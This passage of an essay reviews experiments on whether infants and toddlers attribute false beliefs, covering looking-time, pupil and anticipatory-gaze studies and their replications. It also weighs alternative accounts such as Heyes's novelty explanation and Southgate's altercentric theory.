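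Scott, Baillargeon and colleagues (2010) tested whether infants attribute false beliefs without using a search task, in *Attributing false beliefs about non-obvious properties at 18 months*. Infants saw an experimenter shake two identical-looking red cups, only one of which rattled, and a green cup that also rattled. The experimenter then shook the rattling red cup again, and an agent reached for one of the other two cups. An agent who had missed the earlier shaking should expect the second red cup to rattle like the first, and infants looked longer when this agent reached for the green cup. If the agent had seen the earlier shaking, infants looked longer when she reached for the silent red cup.

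What an agent is told also affects how long infants look. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information*, had one agent move a ball from a box to a cup while another was away. When the absent agent returned and heard "The ball is in the cup!", infants looked longer if she reached for the box. They did not look longer at this reach when she heard only "The ball and the cup!"

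A rule about where people last saw things explains none of these results. A sceptic can add separate rules about misleading hair, sentences and cups that look alike, but only after seeing the results. The infants do well on Buckner's criterion of coping with new cues. However, the same few researchers did most of this work. Also, in every experiment, the agent with the false belief is absent for a while and then comes back. Cecilia Heyes based her explanation on that absence and return, and on doubts about what a long look means.

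### What a long look measures

An infant who sees the same picture repeatedly looks at it for less and less time, a decline psychologists call habituation. If a new picture then holds the infant's attention for longer, the infant has noticed the difference. The violation-of-expectation method compares how long infants look at two outcomes, one of which conflicts with something they are supposed to expect. In the University of Illinois' *Bright Babies* (2005), Baillargeon calls the response to the unexpected outcome a "'whoa' look" and compares it to watching a magic show.

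But infants don't always prefer what is new. In the most influential account of their preferences, published in 1988, Hunter and Ames proposed that infants prefer to keep looking at a stimulus they have just begun to take in, and prefer something new only after enough exposure to it. In their model, the switch comes sooner in older infants and later when the stimulus is complex. According to the research plan for *ManyBabies 5*, a large international study of infants' looking, researchers have used the model to explain findings on topics from face recognition to social cognition, but only some studies have found the switch.

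This makes it hard to interpret an experiment in which the scene is complicated and the familiarization short. Suppose that infants in the third condition had looked longer at the reach into the green box. A researcher could conclude that they expected the actor to go to the toy's real location. But they might have expected her to reach into the green box and looked longer because they still preferred a familiar sight. Unless researchers say in advance which stage they expect infants to be at, either result can support the same conclusion. Onishi and Baillargeon predicted that infants would look longer at the unexpected reach, and found this in all four conditions, so the objection largely doesn't apply to them. It is a bigger problem for studies that explain an unexpected looking pattern afterwards.

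An infant may look longer at a new event because there is more in it to take in, whether or not it contradicts a prediction. *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* describes a computer model that calculates from images how long to keep looking. A version based on expected information gain fitted the behaviour of infants and adults better than one based on surprise. People preferred novelty after long exposure to a stimulus, but the researchers found no preference for familiarity after short exposure, contrary to Hunter and Ames.

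### A novelty account of all four conditions

The looking times in the following table are invented, but they have the same pattern as Onishi and Baillargeon's results.

| Condition | Reach into green | Reach into yellow | Reach that conflicts with the actor's belief | Reach that is newer to the infant, on Heyes's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, green | 12 s | 20 s | yellow | yellow |
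| True belief, yellow | 20 s | 12 s | green | green |
| False belief, green | 12 s | 20 s | yellow | yellow |
| False belief, yellow | 20 s | 12 s | green | green |

The last two columns are identical, so these looking times cannot support one account over the other. Heyes, in *False belief in infancy* (2014), reviewed more than 20 experiments and argued that looking times depend on how far the colours, shapes and movements in the test differ from those the infant encoded earlier. She added retroactive interference, a well-known memory effect in which a later event disrupts memory of what came just before it. In these experiments, the interfering event is the actor's reappearance.

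Notes published with *False Belief in Infancy* give more detail on the four conditions. In the first, infants have seen movements only towards the green box, so a reach into the yellow box is new. In the second, they have just seen the toy move to the yellow box. Heyes supposes that this recent movement outweighs three older ones towards the green box, so a reach into the green box is newer to them than a reach into the yellow one. In the third, the toy also moves to the yellow box, but the actor's return disrupts the infants' memory of the move, so they respond as in the first condition. In the fourth, her return disrupts their memory of the toy's last move, back to the green box, so they respond as in the second.

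Cognition and Culture's *Is submentalizing part of the genetic tool-kit of human social cognition?* identifies the two assumptions behind this account: that infants encode only a restricted set of properties, and that a later event impairs their memory of recent events. Defenders of the belief account reject the first assumption. They say studies of simpler events have already shown that infants see agents acting on objects and not just coloured shapes in motion.

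I think the assumption about memory is weaker than it first appears, because the actor opened the doors at the start of the test trial in every condition. For the assumption to hold, her return must disrupt the infants' memory of the toy's last move when she missed the move but not when she watched it.

Heyes offers a possible answer when discussing a study by Diane Poulin-Dubois and Virginia Chow. Infants in that study first learned whether an agent was a reliable guide to where toys were. They then saw the second condition of the watermelon experiment, and only those with the reliable agent looked longer at the green reach. Heyes suggests that infants pay less attention to an unreliable person's head movements, and so encode the toy's movement less well. In the same way, they may remember a move better if the actor's head follows it.

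One test of the memory assumption counted against her account. *Eighteen-month-olds’ memory interference and distraction in a modified A-not-B task* reports no association between infants' susceptibility to interference and distraction and their anticipatory looking in a false-belief task, although anticipatory looking is a different measure from looking time.

Another result fits her account better than its rivals. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, used the familiar false-belief procedure with 16-month-olds but switched the agent. The infants responded as though the new agent shared the first agent's true or false belief. An infant who represents the first agent's belief has no reason to expect this, nor does one who follows a rule about what a particular person last saw. But if infants respond only to movements and places, it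 should matter little who does the reaching. A defender of the belief account could say that infants assume people share beliefs until they learn otherwise, but then the infants are not tracking what each person knows.

Heyes proposed two kinds of experiment to test whether infants attribute beliefs. One replaces the agent with an inanimate object that produces similar movements and interruptions. If infants are attributing beliefs, this should remove the effect. In the other, what the agent can see depends on something the infants have learned from their own experience, as in the goggles test.

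### Which penguin she thinks it is

Butterfill and Apperly's minimal system, which registers where an agent last encountered an object, correctly predicts where the agent will reach in all four watermelon conditions. It should fail when the agent mistakes one object for another.

Scott and Baillargeon tested 18-month-olds on a mistake of this kind. An agent had two toy penguins, one of which came apart. Each familiarization trial began with this penguin in two pieces, and the agent put a key in its bottom half and assembled it. Later, while she was away, someone assembled the two-piece penguin and put it under a transparent box, then put the other penguin under an opaque one. When the agent returns and sees a whole penguin, she should mistake it for the one that doesn't come apart and look for the two-piece penguin under the opaque box.

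When the agent had been absent while the penguin was assembled, infants looked longer if she reached for the transparent box. When she had watched the assembly, they looked longer if she reached for the opaque one. When she had been absent but had no key in the earlier trials, infants did not look longer at the reach for the transparent box. This fits the belief account, since the key was her reason for wanting a penguin that comes apart.

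A simple registration gives the wrong prediction here. The returning agent is looking at the two-piece penguin, so the system should register it under the transparent box and predict that she will reach there. Defenders of the account could let registrations include the kind of thing the agent encountered, such as "a whole penguin". That would correct the prediction, but it would also remove much of the limit that made the account testable.

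Heyes instead proposes that the agent's return makes infants forget that the whole penguin was recently in two pieces, and that they look longer because they have never seen the agent reach for a whole penguin before. The penguin results therefore count more against the minimal system than against the novelty account.

### Mistaken or only ignorant

Infants might also recognize that the actor doesn't know where the toy is without working out what she believes. The prediction then depends on how they expect ignorant people to behave. If they expect ignorance to lead to error, they should look longer when she reaches into the correct box, as Onishi and Baillargeon found in both false-belief conditions. If they think an ignorant person could search anywhere, they should look equally long at either reach.

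Scott and Baillargeon tested the first possibility by making both penguin boxes opaque or both transparent, so that the returning agent could not tell which one held the two-piece penguin. Infants looked equally long whichever box she chose. They did not seem to expect an ignorant agent to choose the wrong box, so ignorance alone is a poor explanation of the original watermelon results.

It is a much better explanation of the results in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* (2018), by Powell, Hobbs and colleagues. They wanted to relate infants' performance to their later abilities, so they first needed to reproduce the effect. In their first version, 43 infants aged 17 to 20 months saw an actor put a toy tomato in one box and disappear behind a curtain. The tomato then moved to the other box. Each infant saw her reach into both boxes, on separate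 trials. The infants looked for an average of 21.0 seconds when she reached where she had left the tomato and 18.3 seconds when she reached where it really was. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the original effect.

After taking advice from Onishi and Baillargeon, Powell and colleagues replaced the curtain with doors and had a visible person move the tomato, in case infants thought the actor knew that it could move by itself. They also raised the limit on looking time from 30 to 60 seconds, because nearly a quarter of the earlier trials had reached it. With 79 infants, the averages were 18.1 seconds for the expected reach and 16.5 for the unexpected one. In the first test trials alone, a comparison closer to the original design, the averages were 17.6 and 17.4.

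The replicators calculated that their first sample had a 99% chance of detecting an effect about as large as the original. If the effect is that large, a non-significant result should occur in about 1 experiment in 100, and if there is no effect, in about 95 in 100. Their non-significant result therefore favours no effect over one of that size by about 95 to 1. This ratio applies only to the procedure they used, which differed from the original in several ways. For example, their actor handled the tomato at both boxes during familiarization, whereas Onishi and Baillargeon's actor had used only the green box.

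Powell and colleagues acknowledge that they also had no true-belief condition. If infants had looked longer when a knowledgeable actor reached into the wrong box, that would have shown that the display could produce an expectation. Without this condition, the equal looking times could mean that infants made no prediction about an ignorant actor, or that they did not follow the events well enough to predict anything.

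Their other tasks help a little. In one, an experimenter left a toy tiger in a box, and someone moved it to another box while she was out. When she came back and tugged at the first box, 59 of 94 infants helped by going to the box with the tiger, more than expected by chance. This is also a problem for Heyes's account, because many infants evidently still remembered where the toy was after the experimenter returned. In another task, two-year-olds told or showed an experimenter where a toy was an average of 2.16 times if he had missed its move, and 0.97 times if he had seen it.

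Both results are consistent with infants knowing only that the experimenter is unaware of the toy's location. Powell and colleagues cite another study by Beate Priewasser and colleagues that added a third box, which was always empty. When the mistaken experimenter pulled at this box, infants still assumed she was looking for the toy. If they had represented her specific belief, they should have realized that she did not expect to find it there.

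Powell and colleagues think it more likely that 18-month-olds do not reliably form clear predictions from false beliefs than that some detail of the procedure hid the ability. Several other studies had found that infants expect an actor to search correctly when she has seen everything, but have no particular expectation when she has not. On present evidence, their conclusion is the more cautious and better supported one, but it does not explain the original four-condition pattern or the experiments on hair, cups and penguins.

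### Whether to keep the method

Some researchers, such as Markus Paulus (2022), argue that infant psychology should no longer rely on the method. This position has some force because long looks are ambiguous. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues write in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) that a longer look might reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the tasks rarely allow researchers to tell which.

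Francesco Margoni, Luca Surian and Baillargeon defended the method in a 2023 review covering more than 35 years of its use. They pointed to brain and behavioural measures that researchers now use alongside looking times, and to evidence that surprising events prompt infants to learn. If infants revise their expectations after an event, their looking is harder to dismiss as a response to new colours and movements.

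A meta-analysis by Shari Liu's group, described in OneNeuro's *Babies' long looks* (2024), gives the defenders some support. It covered about 20 years of experiments that measured how long infants looked at both unexpected and merely novel events. For example, an infant who has watched a ball roll along the floor might then see it resting on a platform, which is novel but ordinary, or floating in mid-air, which is unexpected. Age best predicted how long infants looked at unexpected events, while how quickly they had become bored best predicted how long they looked at novel ones. If infants responded to both kinds of event in the same way, the same factors should have predicted both looking times.

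This is good evidence that the method can measure more than novelty. It does not show that any particular experiment did so, because infants could respond to impossible physical events as violations and still respond to an actor's reach in the way Heyes proposes.

Other measures do not always agree with looking times. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) measured the pupils of 21 infants aged 9 to 10 months as they watched expected and unexpected outcomes involving actions, object cohesion, number and solidity. Pupil size did not differ between the two kinds of outcome in any of the four domains, and very few alternative analyses would have produced a significant difference. In a further test, the data differed slightly from randomly shuffled data, but the researchers concluded that they could not clearly rule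 out that there was no effect. The sample was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that pupil size can be used to check looking-time findings. It provides little evidence about whether looking time itself works.

*ManyBabies 5* examines when infants prefer novelty. The plan called for at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months, tested in about 40 laboratories. Over 12 trials that vary the complexity of the images, each infant becomes familiar with a computer-generated figure or a fractal pattern and then sees it beside a new one. The researchers originally hoped to finish collecting data in mid-2024, but Lancaster University lists its part of the project as running until the end of August 2026. An overview published by McMillan and colleagues in June 2026 gives no results. Since the images contain no agents, the study cannot test whether infants attribute beliefs, but it could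 help researchers specify in advance which outcome infants of a given age should look at longer in a belief experiment.

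## A bystander's belief that seemed to change the observer's own response

In the watermelon and penguin experiments, infants saw an agent reach for something, and the researchers tested whether the infants had expected it. Kovács, Téglás and Endress (2010), in *The Social Sense*, left out the reach and tested whether an onlooker's belief about an object would affect people's own response to the object, even when the belief was irrelevant to their task. Such an effect would suggest that people register others' beliefs automatically. Kovács and colleagues reported this effect in adults and in seven-month-olds, who were less than half the age of the watermelon infants.

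### A Smurf and a ball

Twenty-four adults watched 40 short animations. In each, a cartoon Smurf put a ball on a table and the ball rolled behind a small panel. The ball then either stayed there or left the scene, and the Smurf walked off before or after the ball's final move. At the end he came back, the panel dropped, and participants pressed a key as soon as they saw a ball. A ball appeared in half the animations regardless of what had happened earlier, so neither the participant's belief nor the Smurf's predicted whether it would be there.

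This gave four conditions: the participant and the Smurf both had reason to expect the ball, only the participant did, only the Smurf did, or neither did. Participants were slowest when neither did. They were faster when they had reason to expect the ball themselves, whether or not the Smurf did (P = 0.002 in each case), and also when only the Smurf did (P = 0.02), by about half a standard deviation. This last effect persisted when a pile of boxes appeared at the end instead of the Smurf (P = 0.04). When the Smurf never appeared, the ball's movements alone made no such difference (P = 0.45).

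The 56 infants took part in four experiments, with 14 in each. Their response was measured by looking time rather than a key press, and the table was always empty when the panel dropped. Infants looked longer at it if both they and the Smurf had reason to expect a ball than if neither did (P = 0.03). They also looked longer if only the Smurf had reason to expect one (P = 0.01), although they had just watched the ball leave. The difference disappeared if the panel stayed up (P = 0.81), so the earlier part of the animation alone did not produce it. It remained when the boxes replaced the returning Smurf (P = 0.02), which makes it unlikely that infants were waiting for him to be surprised.

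### The button press when the Smurf left

Adults also had to press a different button when the Smurf left, to show that they were paying attention. Phillips, Ong and colleagues traced the adult result to this button press in *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind* (2015).

Two groups of researchers, one testing people online and the other in a laboratory, rebuilt the animations from the published description. In three direct repeats, they obtained all the results Kovács and colleagues reported for the first experiment. But they also found that when participants expected the ball themselves, they were slower if the onlooker expected it too, which the original account did not predict.

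| Who should expect the ball | When the onlooker leaves | Speed if his belief helps | Speed in the repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Late | Fastest | In between |
| Participant only | Earlier | Slower than "both" | Fast |
| Onlooker only | Earlier | Faster than "neither" | Fast |
| Neither | Late | Slowest | Slowest |

Participants pressed a button when the onlooker left, and the onlooker's belief was true only if it left after the ball's final move. The timing of the press therefore varied with the onlooker's belief. In the online animations, the onlooker left after 10.8, 13.2 or 16.7 seconds, latest in the "both" and "neither" conditions, and the panel dropped at 21.2 seconds. The gap between the two responses could be as short as 4.5 seconds or as long as 10.4. People are slower to make a quick response soon after making another, an effect called the psychological refractory period.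 Phillips and colleagues proposed that this slowed participants when the onlooker left late.

The measure of the pattern was in effect the sum of the reaction times in the two late conditions minus the sum in the two earlier ones. The difference was 175, 121 and 66 milliseconds in the three repeats. It was still 109 milliseconds when a wall blocked the onlooker's view of the ball throughout, so he could not have had a belief about where the ball went. When participants had to respond to the ball's absence, an onlooker who expected no ball should have sped up their responses, but they were slower with that onlooker than with one who expected a ball.

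The researchers then had participants press the first button as the onlooker returned, at 19.2 seconds in every condition. The difference fell to 12 milliseconds, which was not significant. In another version, they removed the onlooker and had participants respond to a lightbulb that came on at the times when he would have left. The difference returned, at 86 milliseconds, although no one was there to hold a belief. They then showed both the onlooker and the lightbulb and varied the bulb's timing independently of his belief. The pattern disappeared again, but each second's delay in the bulb slowed the response to the ball by 10 to 12 milliseconds. At that rate, the timing in the online animations would produce a difference of roughly 100 milliseconds, about the size of the effect in the direct repeats.

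Kovács and colleagues ran one experiment without the Smurf, but it could not have exposed the problem, because without him there was no departure for participants to respond to.

### What this means for the infants

The infants pressed no buttons, so the artefact cannot explain how long they looked, and Phillips and colleagues say that their experiments do not undermine the infant evidence. But the adult result, which had made it plausible that people of all ages track beliefs automatically, no longer supports that evidence. Phillips and colleagues also point out that, in the animations the infants watched, the onlooker's belief was tied to the order and timing of events.

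The control with the raised panel deals with only some of these differences. It shows that one animation was not more interesting than the other up to that point. But if the order of events made infants more likely to forget that the ball had left, the effect would appear only when the panel dropped and they saw no ball. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* proposes another possibility, that infants become interested in what other people attend to, and argues that this can explain the seven-month-olds' looking times without any reasoning about beliefs. Each experiment had only 14 infants, so the data can do little to distinguish between these explanations.

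### Equal timing for every event

Several researchers disputed the diagnosis for adults. *Measuring spontaneous mentalizing with a ball detection task* (El Kaddouri, Bardi and colleagues, 2020) reports Annabel Nijhof and colleagues' objection that the refractory period lasts a few hundred milliseconds, while the two responses were always more than three seconds apart. Nijhof and colleagues had also not found slower responses in the "both" condition in their own data. El Kaddouri and colleagues add that the task activates brain regions associated with thinking about other minds.

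The objection about the refractory period is a good one, but it concerns why the timing matters. The lightbulb experiments showed directly that the timing does matter when the gaps last several seconds. The brain activity is suggestive, but it does not show what made people press the key faster.

El Kaddouri and colleagues had a better objection to the experiments that moved or removed the first button press. The press was there to make participants watch the onlooker as he formed his belief. Without it, they might have ignored him, and then his belief could not have affected them. The same objection applies when participants are watching for a lightbulb, but not to the experiment with the wall, which kept the button press and still found the pattern.

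The researchers therefore kept the button press at the onlooker's departure, but gave every event the same timing in all four conditions. They also replaced the Smurf with Buzz Lightyear as the onlooker. Among 57 students, those who did not expect the ball found it 12 milliseconds faster when Buzz should have expected it than when he should not (P = 0.028). Across all conditions, Buzz's belief made a difference of 9 milliseconds (P = 0.01), and the participants' own belief made a difference of 30 milliseconds.

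The timing of the button press cannot explain this result, but the evidence for an effect is modest. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-millisecond difference runs from 1.4 to 22.8 milliseconds, and on most reasonable assumptions, a P value of 0.028 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 3.7 in favour of a difference.

The ball's movements also still differed. When only Buzz should expect the ball, it is behind the panel as he leaves and rolls away while he is gone. When neither should expect it, the ball has left the scene before he goes, and it then rolls back into view and out again without going behind the panel. The ball was therefore behind the panel more recently in the first case, and that alone might have made participants readier to see it there. Kovács and colleagues' experiment without a Smurf is evidence against this explanation, but only by about three to one. Running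 the equal-timing version with a lightbulb in place of Buzz would test the explanation properly. For now, the timing of the button press seems to explain most of the original adult effect, and the onlooker's belief may also have a small effect.

Even if the effect were well established, it would still need explaining, because an observer who knows that the ball is gone and that the Smurf thinks it is there has no reason to expect a ball. If the Smurf's belief still affects how the observer responds to the ball, the observer is not keeping that belief fully separate from their own view of the scene. This confusion is the central idea of one theory of infancy.

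### Remembering what someone else saw

Southgate (2020), in *Are infants altercentric?*, asks how infants can seem to take another person's perspective when keeping two conflicting views in mind is hard even for adults, and infants have poor control over competing responses. She proposes that young infants are "altercentric", or centred on the other person, so their own view hardly competes. She attributes this to two features of infancy: infants give priority in memory to events that other people attend to, and they do not yet have a sense of self that would give weight to what they saw alone.

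Suppose a young infant watches with Sally as the chocolate goes into the basket, and then watches alone as Anne moves it to the box. An altercentric infant remembers the first event better and thinks the chocolate is still in the basket. If she expects Sally to go where the chocolate is, she will correctly expect Sally to go to the basket, because she has the same false belief as Sally.

The infant's memory would carry information about what Sally saw, and if the infant used it to predict where Sally would search, it would meet the modest definition of a mental-state representation used here. But the infant would hold it as a fact about the chocolate, with nothing to mark it as Sally's view, so she could not distinguish between the views of two people who had seen different things. To attribute a false belief to Sally, the infant must separate what Sally thinks from what is true.

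Researchers can tell whether an infant is attributing a false belief or is altercentric by testing where the infant expects the object to be, as well as where the infant expects the person to search. Both kinds of infant should expect Sally to search the basket, but one who attributes a false belief to her should expect the chocolate to be in the box, while an altercentric infant should expect it to be in the basket.

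Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, tested where infants expect a hidden object to be. A conveyor belt carried a ball behind one panel while an agent watched. Curtains then hid the agent, and the belt moved the ball behind a second panel. One of the panels then dropped, showing no ball behind it. Eight-month-olds responded as if they expected the ball where the agent had seen it go, while 12-month-olds did not. With no agent present, eight-month-olds' first looks were about 25% longer when the ball was missing from its last location than when it was missing from its first, though the 89% credible interval ran from almost no difference to more than 50%.

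The theory has more difficulty explaining the infants who watched both moves with the agent. They should have remembered the ball's final place especially well, but showed no sign of it. The disappearance of the effect by 12 months is also hard to reconcile with *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective* (Kampis and Kovács, 2021). In that experiment, as Manea and colleagues describe it, 14-month-olds searched a box for longer if an onlooker should have thought it still contained a ball. At that age, the other person's view may interfere with the infant's own without replacing it.

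### Pupils at 9 and 18 months

In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) looked for the same memory error by measuring infants' pupils, which widen with attention and mental effort. They tested 97 nine-month-olds and 79 eighteen-month-olds. An agent watched an object enter one hiding place. The object then moved to another, either while she watched or while a lowered curtain blocked her view. In one set of trials, the object reappeared from its real location or, impossibly, from the first hiding place. In the other set, the agent reached towards one of the two places.

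The table gives the Bayes factors for a difference in pupil size between the two outcomes, averaged over five seconds. A value of 0.15 means the data are nearly 7 times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one.

| Age and agent's belief | Object reappears | Agent reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months, false belief | 15.74 | 0.27 |
| 9 months, true belief | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 18 months, false belief | 0.14 | 0.15 |
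| 18 months, true belief | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The one value well above 1 matches the altercentric theory's prediction. When the agent had missed the move, nine-month-olds' pupils widened more if the object came out of the place where it really was. Infants who remembered the object's location and attributed a false belief to the agent should have shown the opposite pattern.

But the infants were not surprised by an impossible reappearance when the agent had watched everything, even though their memory should have been at its best then. After seeing this result, Tebbe and colleagues suggested that a location matters more to infants when someone is about to reach for it. They note that, when the agent knew where the object was, nine-month-olds' pupils did widen for about half a second after she reached for the empty place. The falling curtain may also have distracted infants from the object's move,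 so that they remembered its first location for reasons unrelated to what the agent had seen. Dropping the curtain in front of an empty space would test this.

Tebbe and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor at each moment of the recording. For about 0.7 seconds, 18-month-olds' pupils were wider when the object came out of the wrong place after the agent had missed its move, with Bayes factors of up to 291. But checking hundreds of moments makes a high value more likely to occur by chance, and the average over five seconds favours no difference. The gaze results are more convincing. Before the object reappeared, 18-month-olds looked more at its real location, with a Bayes factor of 107 when the agent had a false belief and 23 when she had a true one, so by that age they apparently remembered where it was.

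The infants showed no sign of predicting a reach based on a false belief. Their pupil responses did not differ between the agent's two reaches. Before she moved, they looked more at the object's real location, even when she had not seen it go there (Bayes factor 9.68). The pupil result is weak evidence that false beliefs are the difficulty, because 18-month-olds' pupil responses did not differ between a knowledgeable agent's reaches either. The gaze result is stronger, although infants may have just been looking where they knew the object was. Tebbe and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the task to create strong expectations about the agent's actions.

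Infants' pupil responses to the object's reappearance did not predict their responses to the agent's reach in either age group. Southgate's theory implies that the two should have been related, because it says infants correctly predict a mistaken person's actions by relying on their own mistaken memory. The theory also cannot explain, if the bias is gone by 12 or 18 months, why 15-month-olds seemed to expect a mistaken reach for the watermelon, or why 18-month-olds did so with the penguins.

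## Two-year-olds' anticipatory gaze and the attempts to repeat it

Infants who look at a hidden object's location before an agent reaches, as Tebbe and colleagues' 18-month-olds did, are not necessarily predicting the reach. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) had avoided this ambiguity in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds* by removing the object before the reach. They reported that 25-month-olds look in advance at the place where a mistaken person will search, roughly two years before most children pass the Sally and Anne test. Later attempts to repeat the result with two-year-olds have largely failed.

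### A puppet, a ball and two windows

The children watched short films while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. An actor sat behind a panel with two windows, each with a closed box in front of it. In the first familiarization trial, a puppet bear hid a ball in the left-hand box as the actor watched. Then both windows lit up, a chime sounded, and the actor reached through the left-hand window to get the ball. In the second trial, the bear used the right-hand box. These trials showed the children that the actor wanted the ball and that the light and chime came just before a reach.

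Each child then saw one of two test films. In the "seen move" film, the bear put the ball in the left-hand box, moved it to the right-hand box while the actor watched, and went back to close the left-hand lid. A phone rang, the actor turned around, and the bear took the ball away, so the actor should think the ball is in the right-hand box. In the "missed move" film, the phone rang as soon as the bear had put the ball in the left-hand box. The bear moved the ball to the right-hand box behind the actor's back and then took it away, so she should think it is still in the left-hand box. In both films, the actor turned back, the windows lit up, and the researchers noted which window the child looked at first.

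The ball was gone, so it could not draw the child's gaze to either box. The two films also put simple looking habits in conflict.

| What might guide the child's first look | Seen move | Missed move |
|---|---|---|
| Where the actor should think the ball is | right | left |
| Where the ball was first | left | left |
| Where the ball was last | right | right |
| Which box the actor last watched | left | left |
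| Where the actor last saw the ball | right | left |

Southgate and colleagues tested 36 children and excluded 16. Eleven of these had not looked at the correct window in the second familiarization trial, two looked away at the crucial moment of the test, two looked at neither window, and the eye tracker could not be calibrated for one. Of the 20 who remained, 17 looked first at the window that matched the actor's belief (P = 0.003). Nine out of ten did so in the seen-move condition and eight out of ten in the missed-move condition. If belief attribution produces a correct first look 70% of the time, as in the earlier chocolate example, this result is about 66 times as likely under belief attribution as under chance.

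The last row of the table is the familiar behaviour rule, and Southgate and colleagues conceded that their data could not exclude it.

### What the direction of a look adds

Unlike the long looks discussed earlier, an anticipatory look comes before the event and goes to one of two places, so the child makes a prediction that can be right or wrong. Southgate and colleagues also argued that children could not pass their task merely by recognizing that the actor was ignorant. Because both boxes were wrong, even a child who expected an ignorant actor to make a mistake would have no reason to prefer either window.

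Wendy Clements and Josef Perner had used anticipatory looking in 1994, with a toy mouse called Sam who could come out of either of two exits to fetch his cheese. Most young three-year-olds looked at the exit near where Sam had left the cheese, even though they named the other exit when asked. Children younger than about two years and eleven months did not look there. Southgate and colleagues suspected that the experimenter had misled these younger children by wondering aloud where Sam would look, since a toddler might hear this as a question about where the cheese was. They therefore made their own films without narration.

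The method depends on children trying to predict the reach. A child may look at a window only because it has just lit up, or may correctly expect the actor to reach through the left-hand window but keep looking at her face. The familiarization criterion was supposed to exclude both cases, but the later experiments had trouble with it.

### The repeats

In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (2018), Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues filmed new versions of the videos. They used only the missed-move condition, because children who simply look where the ball last was fail it. In their first experiment, 20 of 48 two- and three-year-olds met the criteria, and only seven of them looked first at the correct window.

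In a second, preregistered experiment, the researchers hoped to include at least 50 children in the analysis. They tested 78 25-month-olds but excluded 51 who did not look at the correct window in the second familiarization trial. After other exclusions, 17 children remained, and six of them looked first at the correct window in the test. The researchers then stopped, because at that rate they would have had to test 230 children to include 50.

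They had also made a timing mistake. The light and chime lasted two seconds instead of one, so the children learned to expect a reach 3.75 seconds after the signal began, but the researchers counted only looks in the first 1.75 seconds. A look at the correct window just before the expected reach would not have counted. Schuwerk and colleagues doubted that the longer delay explained the failure, partly because the first experiment had generally shorter delays and similar results.

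They also tested 115 adults. Of the 54 who met the criteria, 36 looked first at the correct window (P = 0.02). Another 29 had failed the familiarization criterion. They surely understood that a woman who wants a ball will reach for the box where she has just seen it go, but their gaze did not show it.

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, followed the original much more closely. The team, which included Southgate and Csibra, used the original films, replacing only the sound of the phone with that of a bell. They also corrected an error in the 2007 article, which gave the time from the signal to the reach as 1.75 seconds instead of 2.75.

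The team tested 160 children in Copenhagen and Budapest. They excluded 70 for inattention, procedural errors or not looking at a window or box in the test. Of the other 90 children, 49 looked at the correct side in the second familiarization trial; guessing alone would have produced about 45. In the test, 22 of those 49 (45%) looked first at the correct side. The shorter time window did not substantially change the results.

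Kampis and colleagues concluded that the 2007 result is unreliable and should no longer serve as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs. They said their own null result could not be interpreted either, because the children had not reliably predicted the actor's reach even when she knew where the ball was. They suggested that films made in 2006 might no longer hold toddlers' attention. A later test in 37 laboratories used new films. They added that their failure to replicate the result does not overturn positive results from versions of the test for other species, including apes.

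### What the exclusions do to the sample

Kampis and colleagues' numbers can be used to estimate how many children were really making predictions. Suppose that *A* of the 90 children predicted the reach and always looked at the correct side in familiarization, while the rest looked at either side at random. Then

*A* + (90 − *A*)/2 = 49, so *A* = 8.

On this estimate, eight of the 49 children who passed had made a prediction and the other 41 had guessed luckily. Suppose that the eight also attribute beliefs and look at the correct side 70% of the time in the test, while the others go on guessing. The expected number of correct looks is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.5 × 41, or about 26. If none of the 49 attributes beliefs, it is 24.5. An experiment of this size has little chance of distinguishing the two cases.

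If all 49 children had been predicting, their 22 correct looks would be about 600 times as likely under chance as under belief attribution. If only eight had been predicting, the ratio would be about 1.5 to 1. The result is therefore strong evidence that the films do not reliably produce belief-based looking, but almost no evidence about whether two-year-olds can attribute a false belief.

The same reasoning weakens the original result. In 2007, 20 of the 31 children with usable data passed the familiarization criterion, which suggests that nine were predicting and 11 were lucky guessers. Even if those nine made no mistakes in the test, we would expect only 14 or 15 of the 20 to look at the correct window, though 17 or more would do so about one time in nine.

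The criterion can also bias the sample. In the original films, the correct window in the second familiarization trial was always the right-hand one, so every child who passed had just looked to the right. Kampis and colleagues found that children tended to look to the same side again in the test. If 100 children understood nothing about the actor and half of them looked right in familiarization, those 50 would pass. If children looked to the same side again 60% of the time, 30 of the 50 would look right in the test. The 50 would score 60% if they all saw the seen-move film, where right is correct, and 40% if they all saw the missed-move film, although the full group of 100 would have scored 50% with either.

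This bias cancels out overall when the two conditions have equal numbers of children, as in 2007. It does not cancel out in Schuwerk and colleagues' experiments, where the correct side in the test was always opposite the correct side in the second familiarization trial, so a habit of repeating one side would have lowered the children's scores. Among the children who looked at a window in the test of the second experiment, 22 of the 41 who had failed familiarization looked at the correct one, compared with six of the 17 who had passed. The bias would produce a difference in this direction, but the groups are too small to show that the difference is real.

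### The defenders' reply

Renée Baillargeon, David Buttelmann and Southgate responded to the failed repeats in a 2018 commentary. As Kampis and colleagues summarize it, they argued that the task may not reliably lead children to predict actions, in which case it cannot measure what they think the actor believes. They also argued that the missed-move condition is harder because the child has to remember what the actor believes while the ball makes an extra journey. They denied that children were just looking where the ball had last been, because such children should have scored well in familiarization and below chance in the missed-move condition. Several repeats had instead found poor familiarization scores and chance performance in that condition.

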